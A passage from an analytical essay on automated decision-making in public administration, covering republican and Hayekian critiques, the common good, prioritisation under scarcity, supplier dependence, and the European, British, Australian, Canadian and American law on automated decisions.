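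The agency could reply that inspectors never announce whom they will check either. This is fair if payments continue and the score only determines whose documents an official reads first, but much less convincing if a high score stops the money. The agency could also announce that it checks one claimant in fifty at random. Marta could not predict whether it would pick her, but she would know the odds and that taking a job did not change them.

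Applying one formula to everyone is not enough to meet Hayek's standard. The formula must also match the published law, and Robodebt's did not.

Hayek's position also has a drawback for people with unusual circumstances. He thinks applying a rule without exceptions can matter more than what the rule says, even if the result seems unjust in a particular case. He distrusts laws that tell officials to do what is "fair" or "reasonable", because such words leave them too much discretion. Under a strict rule, Tomas would know in advance that he owed 400 euros, but he still could not afford to pay.

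Hayek applied these limits most strictly to coercion. *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), a summary from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, explains that he was willing to let governments provide a broad range of social services. He judged policies that involve no coercion by what would best serve the community's interest. His argument therefore applies more directly to fines and debts than to grants, though the distinction may mean little to someone who depends on a grant for food.

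### Self-restraint under monitoring

Nobody told Marta to refuse the job. Hamilton argues that algorithms can change people's behaviour in this way even when nobody interferes. He gives the milder example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. Laniuk compares algorithmic control to the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The prisoners cannot see him, so they behave as if he were always watching. A claimant whose agency monitors her bank account might similarly refuse a loan from her sister in case the deposit looks like income.

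This claim about citizens rests on argument rather than measurement. Hamilton writes mainly about advertising and social media, and Laniuk relies on examples and the comparison with the panopticon. *Robotic Officials and Freedom as Non-Domination* is about public administration, but it mainly contributes a concept, algorithmic domination. The evidence about workers is more direct. Donoghue cites research on drivers who accepted passengers they thought were dangerous because they feared losing their accounts, although Uber's policy allowed them to refuse. This makes it plausible that claimants also restrain themselves, but it does not show how many do or what they give up.

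An agency could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether uncertainty about their payments keeps claimants from taking short-term work. After making sure that such work never causes it to hold a payment, the agency could choose 2,000 claimants at random and tell half of them so in plain language. If the informed group then took more short-term jobs than the others, uncertainty had probably been discouraging people. To judge the effect of automation itself, the agency would also need a comparison with caseworkers, because people behave cautiously towards them too.

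### Nudging citizens

A nudge influences a choice without removing any of the options. Hamilton mentions work by Marianna Capasso, who applies republican liberty to nudges in digital interfaces. A benefits website might nudge Marta by reminding her to report her wages. It might also pre-tick the box for accepting a debt and put the appeal form where few people will find it.

Pettit's theory distinguishes between these nudges. He objects to interference when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. An alcoholic may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard, because it helps him do what he wants. The reminder helps Marta in a similar way, especially if she can turn it off. Hiding the appeal form worsens her choices, and Pettit lists concealing a door among the powers that a doorkeeper should not have.

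Software also makes it easier to nudge each person differently. Suppose a model predicts that Marta will pay a disputed debt if a letter mentions court, while her neighbour will pay after a friendly reminder, and the agency words each letter accordingly. Marta may give up a good appeal out of fear, without knowing that the agency chose the wording because it was likely to make her pay. Experiments could show how often such letters change people's decisions, but the republican objection does not depend on the answer, because Marta cannot contest a method that the agency has hidden from her.

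## Does automation threaten public goods and the common good?

If Marta's agency wrongly holds her payment, she cannot pay her rent. Other harms are shared. When an agency's staff gradually forget how its rules work, or people stop believing its letters, everybody loses a little, including people who will never claim a benefit. Critics describe this as a threat to public goods or to the common good, and often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing.

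### Which shared things are at stake?

Economists call a good public if one person can use it without leaving less for others and if it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. A rent subsidy is not a public good in this sense, because money paid to one tenant cannot go to another and the office that pays it can refuse anyone. The common good is a political idea that covers the conditions and purposes members of a community have reason to uphold together. These may include making sure that nobody sleeps on the street, even though economists class each shelter bed as a private good.

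Lawful administration is nearly a public good. A café owner who has never claimed a benefit still gains from a state that demands money only when the law allows it, and her gain takes nothing from her neighbours. But a government can exclude people from it, as the Dutch tax authority did when it treated the clients of suspect childcare agencies as cheats while most other taxpayers noticed nothing. An economist would therefore call lawful administration an impure public good. The common good sets a stricter standard, because citizens have reason to want lawful administration for everyone.

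Public trust also benefits people who do not share it. If most taxpayers trust the tax office and file honest returns, it needs fewer inspectors, which saves money even for those who distrust it. But trust is valuable only if the office deserves it. Australians who trusted a Robodebt letter, for example, paid money they did not owe.

Administrative competence is partly a public good. An official who spends an hour on one file cannot spend it on another, but any number of colleagues can use what she knows about the rules. Everyone also benefits from a state that can pay a million people in the first week of a flood.

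Agencies have weak incentives to protect these shared goods. Suppose a benefits office saves three million euros a year with software that people dislike. The office keeps the saving in its own budget, while the tax office and the health service share the loss of trust. In the British survey by Dong and colleagues, dislike of an AI system was associated with lower expected trust in the government, which suggests that such losses spread. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* notes that administrative acts affect collective and societal interests as well as individual ones.

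### The argument in five steps

The charge about the common good is easier to assess as a series of premises:

1. Public bodies serve ends that citizens may reasonably dispute.
2. Automation turns those ends into fixed, measurable targets.
3. Officials and citizens then lose the occasions on which they used to question the ends.
4. An organisation whose targets nobody questions will pursue them even where they depart from the common good.
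5. So an automated public body tends to pursue its targets and not the common good.

In a hypothetical example of how this could happen, the law requires an employment office to help people into suitable work, but its software ranks training courses by how many participants stop claiming benefit within 90 days. A two-week course on writing applications gets 60 out of 100 people off benefit in that time, though 35 of them are claiming again within a year. A nine-month welding course gets 45 out of 100 into lasting jobs, but it scores zero because nobody finishes it within 90 days. The software therefore recommends the short course, which helps the office meet its target but gets fewer people into lasting work.

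The first premise belongs more to democratic politics than to either theory of organisation. Weber and Simon both support part of it, since Weber thought calculation could not show which ends are worth having, and Simon thought facts alone could not supply a value premise. The second premise comes mainly from Simon. If organisations steer decisions by supplying the premises for them, software can follow only the premises that somebody has put into a usable form. The third comes mainly from Weber, who described official secrecy and people who become so good at calculation that they stop arguing about ends. Mökander and Schroeder take up this side of Weber when they describe public-sector AI as intensifying a long process of rationalisation. The fourth draws on both writers, since Simon's officials come to identify with their organisation's aims, and Weber's bureaucratic apparatus works for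 whoever controls the top.

Few works argue from both theories. *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (Bullock, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does, and identifies dehumanisation and loss of human control as the critical dangers. Of the six challenges it lists, three seem closer to Weber: fewer tasks for human officials, less control by human managers and a changing bureaucratic structure. The other three are closer to Simon: AI reshapes the limits within which people and machines decide, makes it harder to align an organisation with its values, and alters the balance between formal and informal communication. This last change supports the third premise, because officials often raise doubts about a target over coffee rather than in a report.

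All six challenges concern what happens inside the organisation, so a separate argument is needed to show that they threaten the common good. Bullock and his co-authors think that an organisation that understands these dynamics can use AI and still preserve human dignity and control. They also warn that Weber's and Simon's ideas may become less useful once people and machines run offices together.

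The second premise is too general. Employment offices had 90-day targets long before they had software, and CSET's *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* observes that many concerns about machine intelligence are about how it amplifies the powers of bureaucracies and markets. A language model can also work from a loosely worded aim, such as "suitable work", without a numerical target. The premise fits risk scores and rankings best, because a developer must choose something to measure in order to train them.

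There is some evidence against the third premise. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats about algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. These are self-reports, and officials may not notice how much a score has influenced them. The interviews also concern decision support, where an official still sees the case, so they don't show what happens when software decides by itself.

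The fourth premise matters only where the target differs from the purpose. The two hardly differ for child benefit, where the purpose is to pay a fixed amount for each child and the target is to pay it. They differ greatly for the employment office. The argument is therefore strong for goal rules and predictions about people, but weak for benefit calculators.

*What's old is new*, a handbook chapter, is much bleaker. It argues that AI perfects bureaucracy and that regulation, itself a bureaucratic activity, is unlikely to bring AI under meaningful human control. It adds that democracy cannot solve the problem because mass democracy depends on bureaucracy. This argument is too sweeping, because two bureaucratic processes, a lawsuit and a public inquiry, did expose Robodebt, although years late.

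### Can software set a public goal?

"Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) argues that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Relying on algorithms that few people can follow threatens both conditions, even if the decisions are good. He compares this with rule by a small group of experts, who might also decide well without having a right to rule.

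Danaher's argument is hard to apply to a single benefit claim. Claimants only ever supplied facts for the decisions on their cases, and few could have explained the tax code. The argument is stronger when nobody understands the system well enough to change it on the public's behalf, because then voters cannot take part even indirectly. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022) identifies six threats to legitimacy and recommends a calibrated institutional response. That seems the better conclusion, since a published fee table and a secret fraud score do not threaten legitimacy equally.

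Another objection is that optimisation needs a standard for judging which results are better, and public decisions often lack an agreed one. This would hold even if everyone understood the system. Software that predicts loan defaults can be checked against records of which loans were repaid, but there is no similar record of which past abortion laws were correct. People disagree about what would count as correct, and many decisions help some citizens and harm others. Results are also hard to trace to decisions. If robberies fall after a city adopts a new patrol plan, the cause may be the plan or an improving economy. Whatever the cause, residents may dislike being searched more often.

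Citizens also change their minds about what they want. Software trained on the early decades of Dutch student grants would have learned that women needed less money than men, and more data from the same office would have confirmed it. The practice of giving women less ended because people came to see women's education differently and changed the goal. Elections, a free press and the right to reopen a decision exist partly to allow such changes. On this view, software may help choose the means to a goal, but only citizens should set the goal.

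A defender of automation can accept all of this and reply that parliament sets goals, not benefit offices. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, challenges that reply. She describes public administrations as communities of practice, groups that learn a job by doing it together and rely on tacit knowledge as well as written rules. By arguing with one another and with elected politicians, officials can follow the public's varied and changing view of its own interests. Frost calls this quality "publicness". It gives unelected officials some democratic legitimacy, which she explains through the republican ideal of non-domination.

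Suppose a minister tells housing offices to give homeless families priority. Officials in one district report that many families there sleep on relatives' sofas and never enter a shelter, so shelter records leave them out. The minister then changes the definition of homelessness to include them. A model trained on shelter records would have ranked only the families in those records, without revealing that others were missing. Frost argues that machine learning is largely incompatible with the knowledge and conversation behind such a correction. Removing bias from the model or making it easier to explain would not solve this problem.

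Frost's account describes what officials can do at their best. The Dutch officials who stopped the benefits of 300 families also worked closely together, under ministers who were paying attention, but they were still wrong. Frost also thinks machine learning inevitably impoverishes publicness, which is hard to believe of a model that picks out parcels for inspection. It is more plausible where the model replaces the people who would otherwise have noticed the families on the sofas.

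### Ranking people for too few places

Many agencies now use predictions to decide who gets scarce help first. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and colleagues, 2023) criticises decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future. It identifies seven recurring flaws that better engineering cannot easily remove. One is that officials cannot tell from a prediction what an intervention will achieve.

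Suppose Dora has a 90% chance of being homeless in a year without a support worker and an 80% chance with one. Finn's chances are 60% and 10%. A model that ranks people by risk puts Dora first, though a support worker would reduce her risk by 10 percentage points and Finn's by 50. An office could defensibly choose Dora anyway because she is worse off, but that is a choice about values, and the model makes it look like a technical result.

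In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) set accuracy aside and examine what ranking does even when it works. They use "public goods" in the everyday sense of things that public bodies distribute, including services such as shelter places. In their model, an agency has B places for N people who need help, where B is smaller than N, and policymakers sort everyone into categories.

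Under hierarchical prioritisation, the agency serves the top category in full, then the next, until the places run out. Everyone above the category where they run out gets a place, and everyone below it gets none. Within that category, each person's probability of getting a place is the number of remaining places divided by the number of people in the category. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the B places. If a category has weight w and n members, and all the weights add up to W, each member's probability is wB/(nW), up to a maximum of 1.

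Social groups are not spread evenly across the priority categories. Suppose 400 refugees and 600 other people need shelter, and families come first. Of the refugees, 100 are in families, compared with 60 of the others. If the city has 80 beds, each of the 160 family members has a 50% chance of getting one. On average, 12.5% of all the refugees and 5% of the others would get a bed. The gap is 7.5 percentage points, and refugees are 2.5 times as likely to get a bed. If the city had 580 beds, it could serve all the families and half of everybody else, or 62.5% of the refugees and 55% of the others. The gap would still be 7.5 points, but refugees would be only 1.14 times as likely to get a bed.

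An official who tracks the difference in percentage points would see no change between these two situations, but Moon and Guha argue that a person waiting for a bed is more likely to notice the ratio. When hardly anyone in a group gets help, a few more places can also change the ratio sharply. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, people in the first group are 40 times as likely to get it. Adding one percentage point to both rates reduces that to about 20 times.

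Moon and Guha illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. If only 5% of the shelter population could get housing and families came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would be housed. The difference is about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26% more likely to get housing. Giving families a weight of 0.7 and single adults 0.3 would reduce that relative gap to 13%. Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily, and the city did not necessarily use either rule.

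The weighted rule narrows the gap by giving some of the families' places to single adults, so whether it is fairer depends on why families had priority. A smaller gap also does not always leave anyone better off. If my invented city found 50 more beds, the refugees' rate would rise from 12.5% to 20.3% and the others' from 5% to 8.1%. Both groups would gain, but the gap in percentage points would grow.

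The model also isn't specific to software, since a clerk with a ranked list on paper would produce the same ratios. The claim that people feel the inequality more keenly under scarcity is an inference, because Moon and Guha calculated rates and did not survey people in shelters. Their most useful point for the common good is that a precise ranking can make 80 beds for 1,000 people look like an efficient service. Officials may then work on improving the order of the queue while nobody asks the council for more beds.

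### Knowledge that moves to the supplier

An agency can lose competence without ever deciding to give it up. Suppose an office has 30 caseworkers who know the housing rules from applying them by hand. Three leave each year, and their replacements learn to operate the software instead. After ten years nobody has the old knowledge, though the monthly figures may look the same. The loss becomes visible when parliament changes the law or a claimant asks why the software refused her.

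If a private supplier has the knowledge instead, it also gains bargaining power. For example, an office might be able to run its own system for 2 million euros a year, but only after spending 6 million to rebuild it. Over a five-year contract, that would total 16 million. The supplier could therefore charge up to 3.2 million a year, 60% more than the running cost, before leaving became cheaper for the office. The office might pay this even if it was unhappy with the service.

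According to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, Robert Austin was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter in December 2022 when Texas refused them food stamps, cash assistance and health insurance for the girl. They qualified for all three. Legal-aid lawyers later blamed the state's eligibility system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, which they said had wrongly refused thousands of people. The account comes from the claimants' side, but it shows what lost competence means in practice. Texas was responsible for the decision, but whenever Austin called, he could not reach anyone who could explain it.

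The Foundation for European Progressive Studies' *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book on Sweden, warns of dependence on technology over which people have no meaningful control, though it argues that a good outcome is possible. Outsourcing is only one cause of such dependence. Australia's pension rules became hidden in a mainframe that the government itself runs. A specialist supplier may also know more about software than a small town could learn, so outsourcing can raise total competence while reducing the town's share. The town's share matters more for the common good because voters can dismiss the council but not the supplier's engineers.

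### Contractors paid from savings

A supplier may also have a financial interest in the outcome of the decisions. On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Contractors in six states use AI to screen certain services ordered by doctors, either before the treatment or before Medicare pays for it. The Contrarian reports that the contractors are paid out of the savings from their refusals, and describes this as a design that profits from refusing.

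Suppose, for illustration, that a contractor keeps 10% of the price of each treatment it stops, and a patient needs an operation that costs 20,000 dollars. The contractor earns 2,000 dollars if it refuses the operation and nothing if it approves it. If 30% of wrongly refused patients appeal successfully and the contractor loses its fee in those cases, a wrong refusal still earns it 1,400 dollars on average. To remove this incentive, Medicare would have to charge the contractor about 4,670 dollars for every refusal overturned on appeal, on top of the lost fee. Requiring a clinician to sign each refusal would help less if the clinician worked for the same contractor.

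The article in The Contrarian is an opinion piece and gives no refusal rates, so it does not show that WISeR has refused necessary care. The programme also has a public aim. When Medicare pays for useless operations, patients take risks for no benefit and less public money is left for useful treatment. Even before WISeR, doctors who earn a fee for each operation had a private interest in approving too many. Paying reviewers a fixed fee per case, whatever they decided, would have avoided adding a private interest in refusal.

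Any harm here comes from the payment terms, which people chose, but software increases its scale. A contractor has less to gain from refusing marginal cases if a nurse must spend an hour on each refusal than if a model can find ten thousand such cases overnight.

### What the public gains

Faster decisions and lower costs also serve the public, though critics of automation often treat them as conveniences for the agency. A tenant who gets help in a day may keep her flat. A city that saves 500,000 euros on paperwork could pay for 50 more shelter beds at 10,000 euros each, if it does not cut its budget by the same amount.

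Equal treatment is part of the common good. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, thinks AI could in theory address two persistent faults of American agencies, inconsistent decisions by junior officials in similar cases and imprecise rules. But he warns that opaque systems whose correlations make no intuitive sense threaten the core values of administrative law. Coded rules could address the same faults with little of this danger.

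An explicit target is also easier to dispute than a habit. Critics can challenge a published 90-day target, just as they can challenge the tax office's 500-euro line. This reply fails if the office keeps the target secret, and it only partly works for machine learning, because an office can publish what its model predicts but not a readable list of reasons for each prediction.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) goes further and argues that AI can make an organisation more transparent. It uses the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost because people treat the software as if it had decided. It argues that these arrangements result from how people design the technology and the institution, so people can avoid them. That answers the fatalism of *What's old is new*, but it doesn't show that many agencies will make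 the effort. *Automated decision making and good administration* is more cautious. It examines six values, including carefulness, professionalism and responsiveness, and concludes that the risks can be expected once an agency automates, while the opportunities need active attention from managers. If this is right, an agency that installs software and does nothing else will usually get the harm without the full benefit.

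Refusing to automate can also threaten the common good. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways in which artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) could cause a free society to fail. The state could use such systems to watch and control its citizens, or it could lose legitimacy as private organisations with the same systems became far more capable. These systems would be more powerful than a benefit calculator, but ordinary delays could also weaken the state's legitimacy to a lesser degree. People who wait four months for a public decision may come to think that the state cannot do anything, and stop wanting to pay for it.

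### Weighing harm and benefit in one case

General arguments cannot determine whether an office should adopt a particular system. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) proposes a five-step procedure for deciding. Administrators measure the likely harms and benefits to people's well-being, weigh them by moral principles, and assess the system technically, for instance for accuracy, fairness and legality. They then use decision theory to eliminate clearly inferior options and settle what remains through public deliberation.

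A hypothetical office receives 10,000 claims for emergency rent support a year, of which 9,000 are valid. Officials take four weeks to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 100 valid claims a year. Software would take one day and wrongly refuse 200. Automation would therefore pay 8,800 people almost four weeks sooner, but wrongly refuse 100 more than officials do.

De Fine Licht and Folland suggest questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction and a sense of purpose for the first step. Suppose these show that being paid earlier raises a person's well-being by one point and being wrongly refused lowers it by 60. Simple addition gives 8,800 points of benefit and 6,000 of harm, so by this measure the software does more good than harm.

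The second step can reverse this result. De Fine Licht and Folland defend a harm–benefit asymmetry, under which the reason not to cause a harm is stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, the 6,000 points become 12,000 and the officials win. The result changes when harm counts about 1.47 times as much, and nobody can determine the correct weight from a questionnaire. They tested different weights against standard philosophical examples until the results were consistent, but a weight that gives sensible answers about a drowning child may not suit decisions in a rent office. They also accept that the asymmetry cannot settle every conflict between small effects on many people and severe effects on a few.

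Faster payment may prevent harm as well as provide a benefit, because some tenants will lose their flats during the four weeks. If the office counts the officials' delay as a harm, there are harms on both sides, and giving harm extra weight no longer favours the officials.

The fourth step is more helpful because it makes the office look for other options. Suppose the software pays the claims it accepts and passes its 1,200 proposed refusals to officials, who spend half an hour on each and catch half of the 200 mistakes without adding new ones. This takes 600 hours, less than half of one official's working year. It leaves 100 wrongful refusals, the same number as the old arrangement, and most people still get their money in a day. The old arrangement is slower and more expensive, so the dominance principle eliminates it. Full automation remains an option only because it saves those 600 hours.

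The options this step eliminates depend on which values the office has listed. De Fine Licht and Folland describe a city that allocates public housing and rules out first come, first served because it does worse on accuracy and on parity between groups. But Moon and Guha point out that queues and lotteries arguably offer a stronger kind of procedural fairness. If the city adds that kind of fairness to its list, the queue does better on one value and is no longer dominated.

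In the last step, the office would publish its reasons, involve tenants and staff as well as managers, allow people to challenge the choice later, and put it to a vote if disagreement remained. The tenants might ask what the well-being questionnaires left out. The questionnaires measure effects on individuals, so they would not show that people had begun to distrust the city's letters, or that in ten years no one in the office would know how to decide a claim without the software.

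## What does the law require when a public body automates a decision?

The law on automated decisions mostly protects the person a decision is about. No statute requires an office to keep staff who can decide rent claims by hand, and a tenant could hardly sue because people no longer believe the city's letters. Some of the law's rules apply to every public decision, with or without software. Others apply only if a decision is "solely" automated or a system is "high-risk", and an agency can often avoid them by staying just outside these categories.

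### Authority to automate

A public body always needs a legal power to decide, and in some countries it needs a separate one to let software decide. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", which is leeway to judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) lists only a few uses so far, such as broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration.

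Many German offices never come under this rule. Tax and social welfare have their own codes, which permit full automation unless the individual case gives a reason to involve an official. Other offices can avoid the rule by keeping an official in the process, since German law places few limits on decision support. Internal guidelines can also remove an office's discretion in advance. If a ministry told its offices to waive a fine only for people with less than 500 euros left after rent, the offices would have no choice left to make. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat automation in that situation as a borderline case.

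An authority that breaks the rule may face few consequences. If it automates a decision without the required legal provision, the decision is unlawful but usually not void, and a court may disregard the error as merely formal. The decision is more likely to be void if software made a choice that required discretion.

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, doubt that discretion is a workable test, because nobody can draw a clear line between discretion and the ordinary openness of legal language. Their view is supported by the case of the software that looked for couples "living together", where the law left no discretion but the designers could still choose between three definitions with very different results. They would prefer the law to describe in some detail what a system may do.

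In Britain, by contrast, the Social Security Act 1998 lets "a computer" make the minister's benefit decisions, provided that an official is responsible for operating it. The provision does not limit which of these decisions are suitable for a computer to make.

In Australia, a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). The Office also warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill automates discretionary decisions or would apply fixed criteria where each case should be decided on its merits. These checks do not bind parliament, which probably granted a power to automate decisions in this way for disability support in 2026.

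### Notice and reasons

In Quebec, public bodies must tell people when a decision about them was made exclusively by automated processing of personal information, as the Canadian law firm Blakes (2026) explains. Without knowing that software was involved, people cannot ask how it worked. If they do ask, the body must give them the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and let them put their case to someone who can review it. The duty applies however minor the decision, so it covers a small fee as well as a pension. But if an official signs the decision, it may no longer count as exclusively automated, and the duty would then not apply.

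Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, report that French authorities must explain how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used, where the data came from, and what parameters it applied. This duty applies even if the algorithm only helped an official. An office can still weaken the duty's effect by supplying a list of 200 parameters that no outsider can interpret.

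The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that authorities use to decide who may receive, keep or repay essential benefits. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made the decision. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed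 the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing. The right to an explanation is therefore unlikely to help anyone before that date.

Australia's duty is weaker but covers more systems. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many companies must state in their privacy policies when they use personal information in programs that make significant decisions or "substantially and directly" inform them. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) explains that the duty can cover scores and even spreadsheets with formulas. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved but need not mention individual cases, so a claimant would have to find the policy and work out that it applied to her.

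### Human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, so in practice a benefits claimant is more likely to get safeguards under the article than to avoid an automated decision.

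An organisation could also avoid Article 22 by asking an employee to approve the software's result. The Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

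The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score, though the Court was ruling on a private company that supplied scores to others. Proof is a larger problem, because it is harder to check how strongly an official relied on the score than whether she touched the file. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks the ruling may even weaken protection for this reason. A Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 uses a similar test, covering tools that "materially influence" important decisions. But it exempts state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

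Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias as something overseers should watch for. Public bodies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would help an official who lacked permission to overrule the software, but the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

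Britain loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in early 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the person affected, let her comment on the decision and contest it, and provide a human to intervene if she asks. An official's involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so approving a decision with a quick click should not take it outside these rules, though the person affected will rarely know how quickly the official approved it.

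In the United States, the minimum requirements date from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The state must tell recipients why it intends to stop the payments. They may present evidence and question witnesses against them, and an impartial official must decide based on the law and the evidence from the hearing. These requirements apply whether a clerk or a computer proposed stopping the payments.

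*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) narrowed the rule. The Court allowed the government to stop a disability benefit before holding a full hearing, partly because eligibility did not depend on financial need. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government. A faulty system should strengthen the claimant's case under this test because it raises the risk of error, but the claimant first has to show that the system is faulty.

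### Assessment before use

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify a supervisory authority, but it does not need the authority's approval.

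This duty does not cover several kinds of system. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only carries out a preparatory task, but not if it profiles individuals. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that the Act has no corresponding rule for a tool outside the list that severely affects people. The Act's definition of AI also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, would therefore probably have needed no assessment even if the Act had applied in Australia.

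Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers much simpler software. The federal treasury board's secretariat introduced it in 2019 for systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in administrative decisions. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. Software may make the final decision alone at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV.

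The department answers the questions itself, and good answers about safeguards can lower the level. Suppose a system gets 56% of the possible risk points, which puts it in level III. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the department may deduct 15% from the risk score. The system then falls to level II and no longer needs a human to make the decision. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department gets the deduction for planning them.

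Departments must also publish the completed assessments. Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools in Canada that found published government assessments for only 4%, or about 12 tools. Some of the others may not have needed one under the directive, but the figure still suggests that the public can seldom check whether a department assessed a tool.

### Public registers

A register should let people discover a system before it harms them. Canada's federal register lists 409 systems, but 24.4% of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Das and colleagues also found that the entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's results, and that many mention no risk of error. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register, though others may have had nothing to report.

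One entry describes Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other registered system, but the entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags, so a flagged traveller cannot use the register to find out what happened. Das and his co-authors studied the register and not the systems themselves, so the missing detail does not prove that the officers lack training. Chinook, which the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, and they do not know whether the department left it out or listed it under another name.

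Other registers have different gaps. The AI Act will require public bodies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. Government policy is the main basis for Britain's register, so a claimant cannot easily go to court over a missing entry. Australia has no comparable register for automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in the information regulator's review of 23 agencies, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none had published a policy on how they use it.

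### Review by a court

Courts can apply ordinary administrative law to software. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a system that profiled people to detect social security fraud, because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards. In an earlier dispute over Aerius, another Dutch system, the Council of State held that authorities must disclose the main choices behind such software promptly and on their own initiative. Kastanas and Pavlidis cite both rulings. This duty to disclose is particularly useful because claimants can hardly challenge the software's assumptions without seeing them.

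A British case shows that judicial review can get a coded rule changed. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers received their wages at the end of each month. When payday fell on a weekend, their employers paid early, and the Universal Credit system counted two wages in one month and none in the next, so their benefit rose and fell although their earnings had not changed. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the minister not to correct this, and the government changed the regulations. The change also helped other claimants with the same problem, most of whom had never gone to court.

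In many cases, no judge rules on the agency's method. People miss the deadline or cannot pay a lawyer, and the agency can concede to the few who persist before the case is decided. Robodebt continued for years although a tribunal had repeatedly rejected its calculations.

### Software scores, an official signs

In an invented case, Daniel receives a means-tested housing benefit. A machine-learning model scores his risk of undeclared income at 88 out of 100. Vera, an official, sees the score and a draft letter ending his benefit. She has two minutes for the case. She may reject the draft, but she has done so for only two of the last 100 claimants. She signs the letter, which tells Daniel only that "available information" suggests he is no longer entitled.

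| If the rule applied where Daniel lives | Would it protect him? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's section 35a | No | An official took part |
| Quebec's duty to notify | No | The decision was not exclusively automated |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Perhaps | He would have to show that Vera relied strongly on the score |
| Britain's 2025 rules | Perhaps | It depends on whether her involvement was meaningful |
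| France's duty to explain | Yes, unless a secrecy exception applies | The algorithm contributed to the decision |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | The model helps decide who keeps a benefit |
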